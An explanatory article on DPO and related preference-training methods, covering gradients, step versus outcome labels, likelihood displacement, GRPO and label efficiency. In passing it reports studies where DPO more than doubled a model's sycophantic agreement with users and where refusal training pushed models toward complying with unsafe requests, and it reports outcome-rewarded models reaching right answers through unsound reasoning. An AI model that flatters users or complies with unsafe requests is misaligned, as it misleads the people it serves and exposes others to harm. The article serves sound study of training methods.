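# Sample efficiency and intermediate-step feedback in preference-based training of language models

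## How preference pairs train a language model

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons. A person, another model or an automatic check compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then shifts the model toward the better response and away from the other. This usually happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate example answers. Comparisons became popular partly because deciding which of two summaries is better takes less effort than writing a good one.

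A comparison also provides very little information. It gives one bit about a response that may be thousands of words long, and it doesn't identify the sentence or line of arithmetic that made the difference. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Some researchers try to improve sample efficiency, which means reaching the same performance with fewer comparisons. (It is also called label efficiency, to make clear that it refers to the number of labels and not computing time.) Others attach the feedback to intermediate steps of a response. Both groups start from the same training method.

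### Policies, reference models and pairs

A language model generates text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

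Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally from just before preference training began. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ compares the two models and is zero where they agree. A log-ratio of 2 means that training has made the response about seven times more likely.

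A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For example, the prompt might ask how much change a buyer gets from a 20-dollar note after buying four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars. The chosen solution reads "4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3". The rejected one reads "Four pens cost 12; 12 + 5 = 18; 20 − 18 = 2". Its first step is right, its second is wrong, and its third follows correctly from the second. The pair records only that the chosen solution is preferred to the rejected one.

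### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such pairs, one needs some link between "better" and a number that training can push up. Nearly all the methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends on the two scores:

$$P(\text{response 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

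Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

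The older way of using this model has two stages, and the whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual version. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, that is, training to imitate good example answers. The developers sample pairs of responses from that model and have people mark the better one. They then train a reward model, often the same network with one extra layer that outputs a single number, to minimise

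$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. This loss shrinks as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one.

In the second stage the reward model takes the place of the human judges. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (for years, usually one called PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

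$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces, and $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is. Without it, the policy could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model was never accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

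All this takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, list four models that must be held in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the final reward for a partly written response. The policy must also generate new text throughout training.

### Direct preference optimisation

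Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to put the reward on the left:

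$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $h^*$ is the log-ratio of the best policy $\pi^*$ to the reference model. The awkward term, the one with $Z(x)$, now depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the pair:

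$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[\, h_\theta(x, y_c) - h_\theta(x, y_r) \,\big] \Big)$$

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x, y_c)$ measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and $h_\theta(x, y_r)$ does the same for the rejected response. Each log-ratio times $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward. The logistic function turns the gap between the two rewards into the probability of the recorded preference, and the minus sign and logarithm turn a high probability into a low loss. Each update therefore raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round.

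In the shopping problem, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the logistic function returns 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the correct solution has a log-ratio of 1.5 and the incorrect one has a log-ratio of −2.5, a gap of 4. Multiplying the gap by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 0.4, so the probability of the recorded preference rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

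$\beta$ has the same role here as in the two-stage method, though its effect is less obvious. For the formula to give the chosen solution a 90% chance of being preferred, the gap between the log-ratios must reach about 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning did slightly better, but he expects the starting model and the data to matter far more than the choice of algorithm. That would explain why DPO stayed in wide use, since it takes little enough compute that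 developers can try many datasets.

### Making pairs from checked answers

Choosing the better of two summaries is partly a matter of taste, but a program can judge solutions to a word problem by checking them against the known answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems much like the one about the pens, with about 7,500 training problems. For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions from the model and sorted them by whether the final number matched the known answer. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct group so that every problem had at least one correct solution. They then drew ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and excluded problems the model never got wrong. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

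Pang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on those pairs, used the improved model to generate a new set, and repeated the process. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. The model is old by now, so these scores are of historical interest. The training loss added a term to DPO that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen solution. With plain DPO, which lacks this term, the first round reached only 61.8%.

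The procedure checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. A third solution to the shopping problem might be "12; 12 + 5 = 18; 20 − 18 = 3". It makes the same wrong addition as the rejected solution, then a wrong subtraction that happens to cancel the error. Because the final answer is 3, the solution counts as correct, and training can use it as the chosen half of a pair.

An outcome label is a judgement on a whole response or only on its final answer, while a step label is a judgement on a single intermediate step.

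| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 12 (right) | 12 + 5 = 17 (right) | 20 − 17 = 3 (right) | right |
| Rejected | 12 (right) | 12 + 5 = 18 (wrong) | 20 − 18 = 2 (follows from step 2) | wrong |
| Lucky | 12 (right) | 12 + 5 = 18 (wrong) | 20 − 18 = 3 (wrong) | right |

Annotators need a rule for labeling steps like the one in the middle row, where the subtraction 20 − 18 = 2 is correct but 2 dollars is the wrong change. Standard DPO does not use step labels. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that every token of a rejected response contributes to the penalty, including those that state correct intermediate results.

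### Where the responses come from

Pairs also differ in which model produced the responses and when. On-policy data are sampled from the current policy, while off-policy data come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. Separately, training can be offline, using a fixed set of pairs, or online, gathering new pairs as the policy changes. DPO as first published is offline. Its pairs ideally come from the model that serves as the reference, so they are on-policy at the first update and slightly more off-policy with each later update. Pang and colleagues train in rounds that fall between offline and online, using a fixed set of pairs within each round and a new set at the start of the next.

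Training on pairs drawn from the updated model seems to help. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs drawn from the original model, one round of training reached 74.8%. Two rounds, the second on pairs from the updated model, reached 78.0%. But this result comes from one model on one kind of problem, and the second round also replaced the reference model with the newer version, so the new pairs may not account for the whole gain.

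### Preference training in a current pipeline

The Olmo 3 models show how these methods fit into a full training process, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after the initial training on raw text. The first is supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The second is DPO, on pairs drawn from a pool of 200,000 prompts. The third is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, mostly with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematics answer matches or code passes its tests. The version for everyday chat goes through the same stages, but with a second round of supervised fine-tuning before DPO (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026).

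The DPO stage improves benchmark scores modestly. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 on a selection of benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding only reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9, adding only DPO raised it to 72.7, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

The institute made the preference pairs for its Olmo 3 reasoning model in a more unusual way. The previous generation, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents, used on-policy preference data. For the Olmo 3 model, the chosen response always comes from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model from another developer, and the rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family, without any comparison of the two texts or check of their answers. The theory behind this, called delta learning,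 is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Ettinger and colleagues report a result that supports it. An intermediate version of Olmo 3 scored 70.3. Training it further to imitate the strong model's responses lowered its score to 64.5, but DPO on the same responses, each paired with a weak one, raised it to 72.9.

Training on such crude labels can also produce behavior that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model, whose DPO data combine 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more of this agreement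 than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

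## What a final-answer label does to the steps of a solution

A label on a whole response affects the model through the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each weight update. Writing out the DPO gradient token by token shows which parts of a solution a single label makes more or less likely.

### One coefficient for the whole pair

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(u)$, where $u = \beta\,[h_\theta(x, y_c) - h_\theta(x, y_r)]$. Its slope with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model never changes, so new weights alter a log-ratio only through the policy's own log-probability, which is a sum with one term per token. An update therefore moves the weights in the direction

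$$w \left[\, \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t}) \right], \qquad w = \beta\, \sigma(-u)$$

Here $y_{c,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the chosen response and $y_{c,<t}$ is everything before it. Rafailov and colleagues give the same expression for whole responses. Each gradient in the sums points toward weights that make one token more likely in its context. The coefficient $w$ comes from the pair as a whole and multiplies the gradient for every token of the chosen response and, with a minus sign, for every token of the rejected one.

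In the shopping problem, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, $w$ is 0.05 before the first update. Once training has opened a gap of 4 between the log-ratios, $w$ is 0.04. If the gap were 4 in favor of the rejected solution, $w$ would be 0.06. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the update without this coefficient could make the model degenerate. But the coefficient doesn't distinguish correct steps from mistaken ones within a solution. Before the first update, the correct "Four pens cost 12" and the mistaken 18 in the rejected solution both have a weight of −0.05.

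Equal weights have unequal effects, because the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability rises. The model computes probabilities from a score it gives each possible token. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, which is 0.8 for a token with a probability of 20% and 0.01 for one at 99%. After "20 − 18 =", a competent model is almost sure to write 2, so this correct subtraction initially receives very little of the downward push.

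### Text that both responses share

The one exception is an opening that both solutions share word for word, whose terms cancel exactly. Suppose the rejected solution had begun with the same words as the chosen one, "4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 =", and only then gone wrong with 18. Each token of that opening would appear in both sums after the same preceding text, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its two terms would cancel. The opening would also drop out of $w$, since it adds the same amount to both log-ratios. The first remaining terms would be those for 17 and 18, and they would push the model toward 17 at the point where the solutions diverge.

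After that point, the gradients no longer cancel exactly. Both solutions continue with "; 20 −", but this text follows 17 in one and 18 in the other, so its gradients differ. The probability of the shared opening can still rise or fall, even though its own gradients cancel, because the remaining terms change weights that the model also uses to produce the opening.

In plain DPO, an opening shared by both responses contributes nothing to the gradient, but some published methods do not account for this. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a DPO variant for solutions that branch from a common beginning, which masks the shared tokens to remove their "adverse effects". With the plain DPO loss, the mask changes neither the loss nor the update. It would matter only with a loss that treats the two responses unequally, for example by dividing each log-probability by the length of its response.

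A more common criticism is that DPO penalises correct steps. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, credit it to the paper that introduced Step-DPO, a method that trains on alternative next steps after the same correct opening. According to that paper, rejecting an entire solution may penalise the correct steps before the mistake. Those steps receive no direct penalty if the rejected solution copies the chosen one word for word up to the mistake, but they do if it makes the same calculations in different words, as in the shopping problem. Pairs built from independently sampled solutions, like those of Pang and colleagues, probably share little more than stock opening phrases, so the criticism mostly holds for them.

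The contents of the other pairs also matter. Suppose that, in ten pairs for the shopping problem, "Four pens cost 12" opens three chosen solutions and two rejected ones. Before the first update every pair has a coefficient of 0.05, so the penalties cancel two of the three rewards and leave a net weight of 0.05 in favor of the sentence. This averaging allows some rough credit assignment from outcome labels, but it takes many pairs and works less directly when solutions rarely repeat each other's wording.

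The problem is easier to see in structured data. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract facts from text as machine-readable records. A correct record and an incorrect one may differ in a single label and share nearly all their brackets, field names and formatting. Fodeh and colleagues show that the DPO update can spread over this formatting, even though only a few tokens determine whether the record is right, and that the gap between the two responses can widen while the correct label becomes less likely.

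### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The opposite error occurs when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. If the lucky solution to the shopping problem is the chosen one in a pair, training gives its statement that 12 + 5 = 18 the same positive weight as its correct first step.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this combination appears in competition mathematics, using 204 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and an online problem collection. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025 trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning with the help of reference solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different people.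 A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

On the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof, 117 answers (80.1%) were right but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound, so about half of the correct answers came with valid reasoning. On the IMO problems, 13 of 31 answers were correct, and none of the 13 had a sound derivation. The flaws included guessing from a few examples, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities.

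These rates depend on a strict standard that counts missing justifications as well as false statements against a solution. The study has no comparison group of models trained without outcome rewards, so it can't show that such rewards caused the flaws. Guo and colleagues also give a headline figure of 57.7% for the share of sampled solutions from the online collection that contain flaws, but in their table 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which would leave 42.3% flawed.

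In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on outcome rewards. Four annotators examined its solutions that reached correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the unsound ones into six types.

| Type of flaw | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, and $x$ turns out not to be zero | 34 |
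| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, as when crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The model checks a few cases and asserts a rule for all of them | 21 |
| Miracle step | The correct expression appears with no valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the best case happens to be | 18 |
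| Irrelevant error | The model finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors would do more damage than others in a chosen response. Neglected preconditions, the largest group, are gaps in methods that otherwise work, whereas crossing out sixes will nearly always give the wrong answer on another fraction.

The lucky shopping solution looks like a numerical coincidence, but it would be closer to a miracle step if the model wrote 3 because it had already seen the answer somewhere. Mang and colleagues tested for this kind of recall by making the model answer without any working. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to list 64 candidate answers per problem. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of problems where the model had produced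 a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw.

Mang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised answers during its initial training. They doubt that lucky guessing explains it, because the possible answers are many and varied, and the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in a single attempt even with its working written out. Memorisation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Sixty-four candidates give the model many chances to guess correctly, and the difference between 83% and 63% is based on a small number of miracle steps.

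Larger models made such mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only with unsound reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult and all four are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced.

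As a remedy, Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to grade the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem, and used its grades to train a language model with reinforcement learning. After training on outcome rewards, the language model reached the correct answer with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of problems from a 2024 competition. After training on rubric rewards, it did so on 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. However, this method needs a rubric for every training problem, while outcome training needs only the answer.

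### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO training can also make the whole chosen response less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. In the shopping problem, log-ratios of 1.5 for the correct solution and −2.5 for the rejected one give a gap of 4, and so do log-ratios of −3 and −7. The loss is 0.51 in both cases, but in the second the correct solution is about 20 times less likely than under the reference model.

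Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. Since probabilities sum to one, some other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are equally good, such as the same solution in different words, but harmful if they are worse.

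Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a condition for it. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small update with step size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx \eta w \left( \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r \right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx \eta w \left( g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2 \right)$$

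The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ measures how far the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way. When it exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$, the update that lowers the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's. For example, if $\|g_c\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 9$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 5$, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4, in units of $\eta w$. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 3, so the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was the longer one, which makes this outcome more likely. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that the inner product increases as the two responses share more tokens.

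Correct steps that appear in both solutions can therefore cause displacement through this overlap, but Razin and colleagues also produced displacement with answers only one token long. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, first trained them to give the preferred token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

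This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model computes a vector from the text so far, called a hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As an invented example, suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and their vectors are (3, 1) and (4, 0), while the vector for "Yes" is (−3, 1). The first coordinate represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), and moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. "No" gains 2 on "Never", but "Yes" gains 6 on "No". The subtraction cancels most of the negation the two words share, and the result points away from negation because "Never" has the larger first coordinate.

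For longer responses, Razin and colleagues worked out a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. The expression has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition with the sign reversed, but computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

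To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, and in the subsets with the lowest scores the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. This fits poorly with the usual account, which Dutulescu and colleagues repeat, that the chosen response becomes less likely particularly when the two texts differ in only a few tokens. Near-identical wording may be one source of similar hidden embeddings, and perhaps not the main one in ordinary chat data. Pairs with a long rejected response also tend to score high regardless of content, because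 almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive.

The most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to increase refusals in chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal to another had moved probability toward compliance.

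Displacement often does less damage than this. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved ordinary instruction-following in many models, which suggests that the probability often moves to acceptable answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that when both responses come from the model being trained, it isn't obvious that the chosen one should become more likely, since it may only be the better of two mediocre attempts. The harm is clearer when the chosen response is a verified mathematical solution, because that is usually worth keeping. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

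### Remedies that act on whole responses

The most direct remedy is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO, which subtracts the chosen solution's average log-probability per token from the loss. For a solution of 100 tokens, this adds 0.01 to the weight of each chosen token, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. The added weight stays constant while $w$ shrinks, so it makes up a larger share of the total as the gap widens.

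Pang and colleagues saw the log-probability of the chosen solutions fall during training with plain DPO and rise with the added term, which may help explain why the term raised first-round accuracy by 11 points. Training the model to imitate the chosen solutions before running plain DPO gave accuracy 1.5 points lower than plain DPO alone. Imitation alone reached 65.2%, well below the version with the term, and it made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones. The model seems to have benefited from both the added term and the training against wrong solutions. However, the term does nothing about lucky solutions, because it gives their false steps the same extra weight as everything else.

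DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more selective. According to Yuan and colleagues, its loss is the same as DPO's unless the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, in which case it adds a penalty. In the shopping problem, the penalty would apply when the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of −3 and −7, but not when they have log-ratios of 1.5 and −2.5.

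Another option is to weaken the push against the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by multiplying the rejected log-ratio by a number slightly below one. This helps the chosen response when the two gradients have a positive inner product, as they did in 71.4% of pairs in the test split of a public dataset. (Plain DPO makes the chosen response less likely only when that product exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$.) The change also narrows the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the multiplier close to one.

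One of their examples of similar responses is a pair in which both read "Female." Plain DPO learns nothing from such a pair because every term cancels. Scaling down the rejected side makes the cancellation incomplete, so the shared text becomes slightly more probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) varies the strength of the update for each pair based on how probable the responses currently are.

Finally, developers can remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding a likelihood term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals further. However, they measured only refusals, and a model that refuses more may also be less helpful.

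Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept, so filtering wasted at least 85% of the labels. The loss matters less in this case because many of the discarded labels only recorded which of two refusals a reward model scored higher. It would be harder to accept if the labels were human comparisons or checked solutions to difficult problems.

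### The same damage in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method common in the training of reasoning models, shares these problems with DPO because it also applies one judgement to all the tokens of an answer. For each problem, the policy samples a group of answers, and a program typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight for every token in that answer. If six of eight answers are correct, each token of a correct answer has a weight of 0.58 and each token of an incorrect one has a weight of −1.73. GRPO therefore heavily penalises the few incorrect answers to an easy problem, including any correct steps they contain.

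Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of those penalties in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They took models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers per problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each problem, they made a single update to the original model and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They then repeated the update with the negative weights set to zero.

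On many problems, the full update made the correct answers only slightly more likely, and on some it made them less likely. Without the penalties on incorrect answers, the increase was often several times larger. The problems with the smallest increases had incorrect answers that were nearly right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. In one example, the model listed the primes below 30 correctly, then left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and counted eight odd primes instead of nine. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as heavily as the miscount. An extension of the similarity score from Razin and colleagues identified the affected problems better than chance. For one model, it found half of the ten problems with the smallest gains, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking.

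Penalizing incorrect answers may still help training. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model without any penalties, it averaged 39.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. This is weak evidence, because one benchmark has only 30 questions and a single answer there changes the average by about half that difference, but it agrees with what Pang and colleagues found for imitation without rejected solutions. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens, a form of token weighting, which raised the averages of the models they tested by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO.

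Agents that call a search engine can have the same problem. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make it worse. One is similarity between correct and incorrect responses, as before. The other is an incorrect response to which the model already assigns low probability, because GRPO then gives that response's tokens disproportionate influence on the update.

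## Why preference training needs many labels

Outcome labels can roughly distinguish good steps from bad ones, but only when averaged over many labeled pairs. Several separate factors increase the number of labels needed, and addressing one may not help with the others.

### Labels and computing time

Developers can often use fewer labels by using more computing time. In two-stage training, for example, the trained reward model can score any number of new responses without further human judgements.

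In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such extra computation. Before reinforcement learning, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. PPO raised the average to 52.3 with four sampled responses per prompt and to 53.0 with sixteen. When they used a reward model with 32 billion parameters instead of 9 billion, trained on the same data, the average was 53.5 with four responses and 53.6 with sixteen. The improvements over 52.3 required more computation but no new labels, and they soon leveled off.

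DPO saves computation but may need more preference pairs. Researchers who call a method efficient can mean that it needs less computation or fewer pairs.

### One bit at most

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A label provides the full bit only if the rater never makes a mistake.

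Suppose instead that the rater picks the better response 75% of the time. Before the label arrives, each response has an even chance of being the better one, which is an uncertainty of one bit. Afterwards, the marked response has a 75% chance. The remaining uncertainty is

$$H(0.75) = -0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

so the label has supplied 1 − 0.811, or about 0.19 bits. A rater who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies only 0.03.

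If each response is 300 tokens long, 0.19 bits per comparison comes to about 0.0003 bits per token across the pair. Finding the decisive token among 256 candidates takes 8 bits. A perfect rater could find it in 8 well-designed comparisons, each of which rules out half of the remaining tokens. A rater who is right 75% of the time would need at least 43. The real number is probably far higher, because ordinary pairs differ in many places at once and aren't designed to isolate a token.

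This calculation assumes that the rater errs equally often on every pair. A rater who was always right about half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also be 75% accurate. If the developers could tell which pairs were which, each label would carry one bit for the first half and zero bits for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits.

A model can also learn from the text of the two responses in a pair, as well as from the label. Olmo 3 improved after training on pairs that matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, even though nobody had compared the two texts.

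### Pairs the model already predicts

A preference label supplies a full bit only when the model considers both responses equally likely to be better. If the model already gives one response a 90% chance of being better, even a perfect rater's label supplies only 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, the average is 0.08 bits.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that each pair's contribution to the average DPO gradient is proportional to the true preference probability minus the probability the model predicts. Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B 75% of the time and the model predicts exactly that. Each label for A pushes toward A with a coefficient of $0.25\beta$, and each label for B pushes toward B with a coefficient of $0.75\beta$. Three labels for A therefore cancel one for B, so further labels on this pair move the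 weights back and forth but give no net push on average.

As training proceeds, more of a fixed dataset falls into this category. One response is to search for the pairs the model still gets wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes doing this with human checks and automatic judges while training a reward model in rounds. The process kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs collected. Such a search can still waste labels if it happens only after someone has paid for them.

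### Noisy labels

Raters make mistakes, and a mistake does the most damage where the model was already right. If the model correctly gives response A a 90% chance of winning, a label for A has a coefficient of $0.1\beta$ and a label for B has one of $0.9\beta$, so one wrong label offsets nine correct ones.

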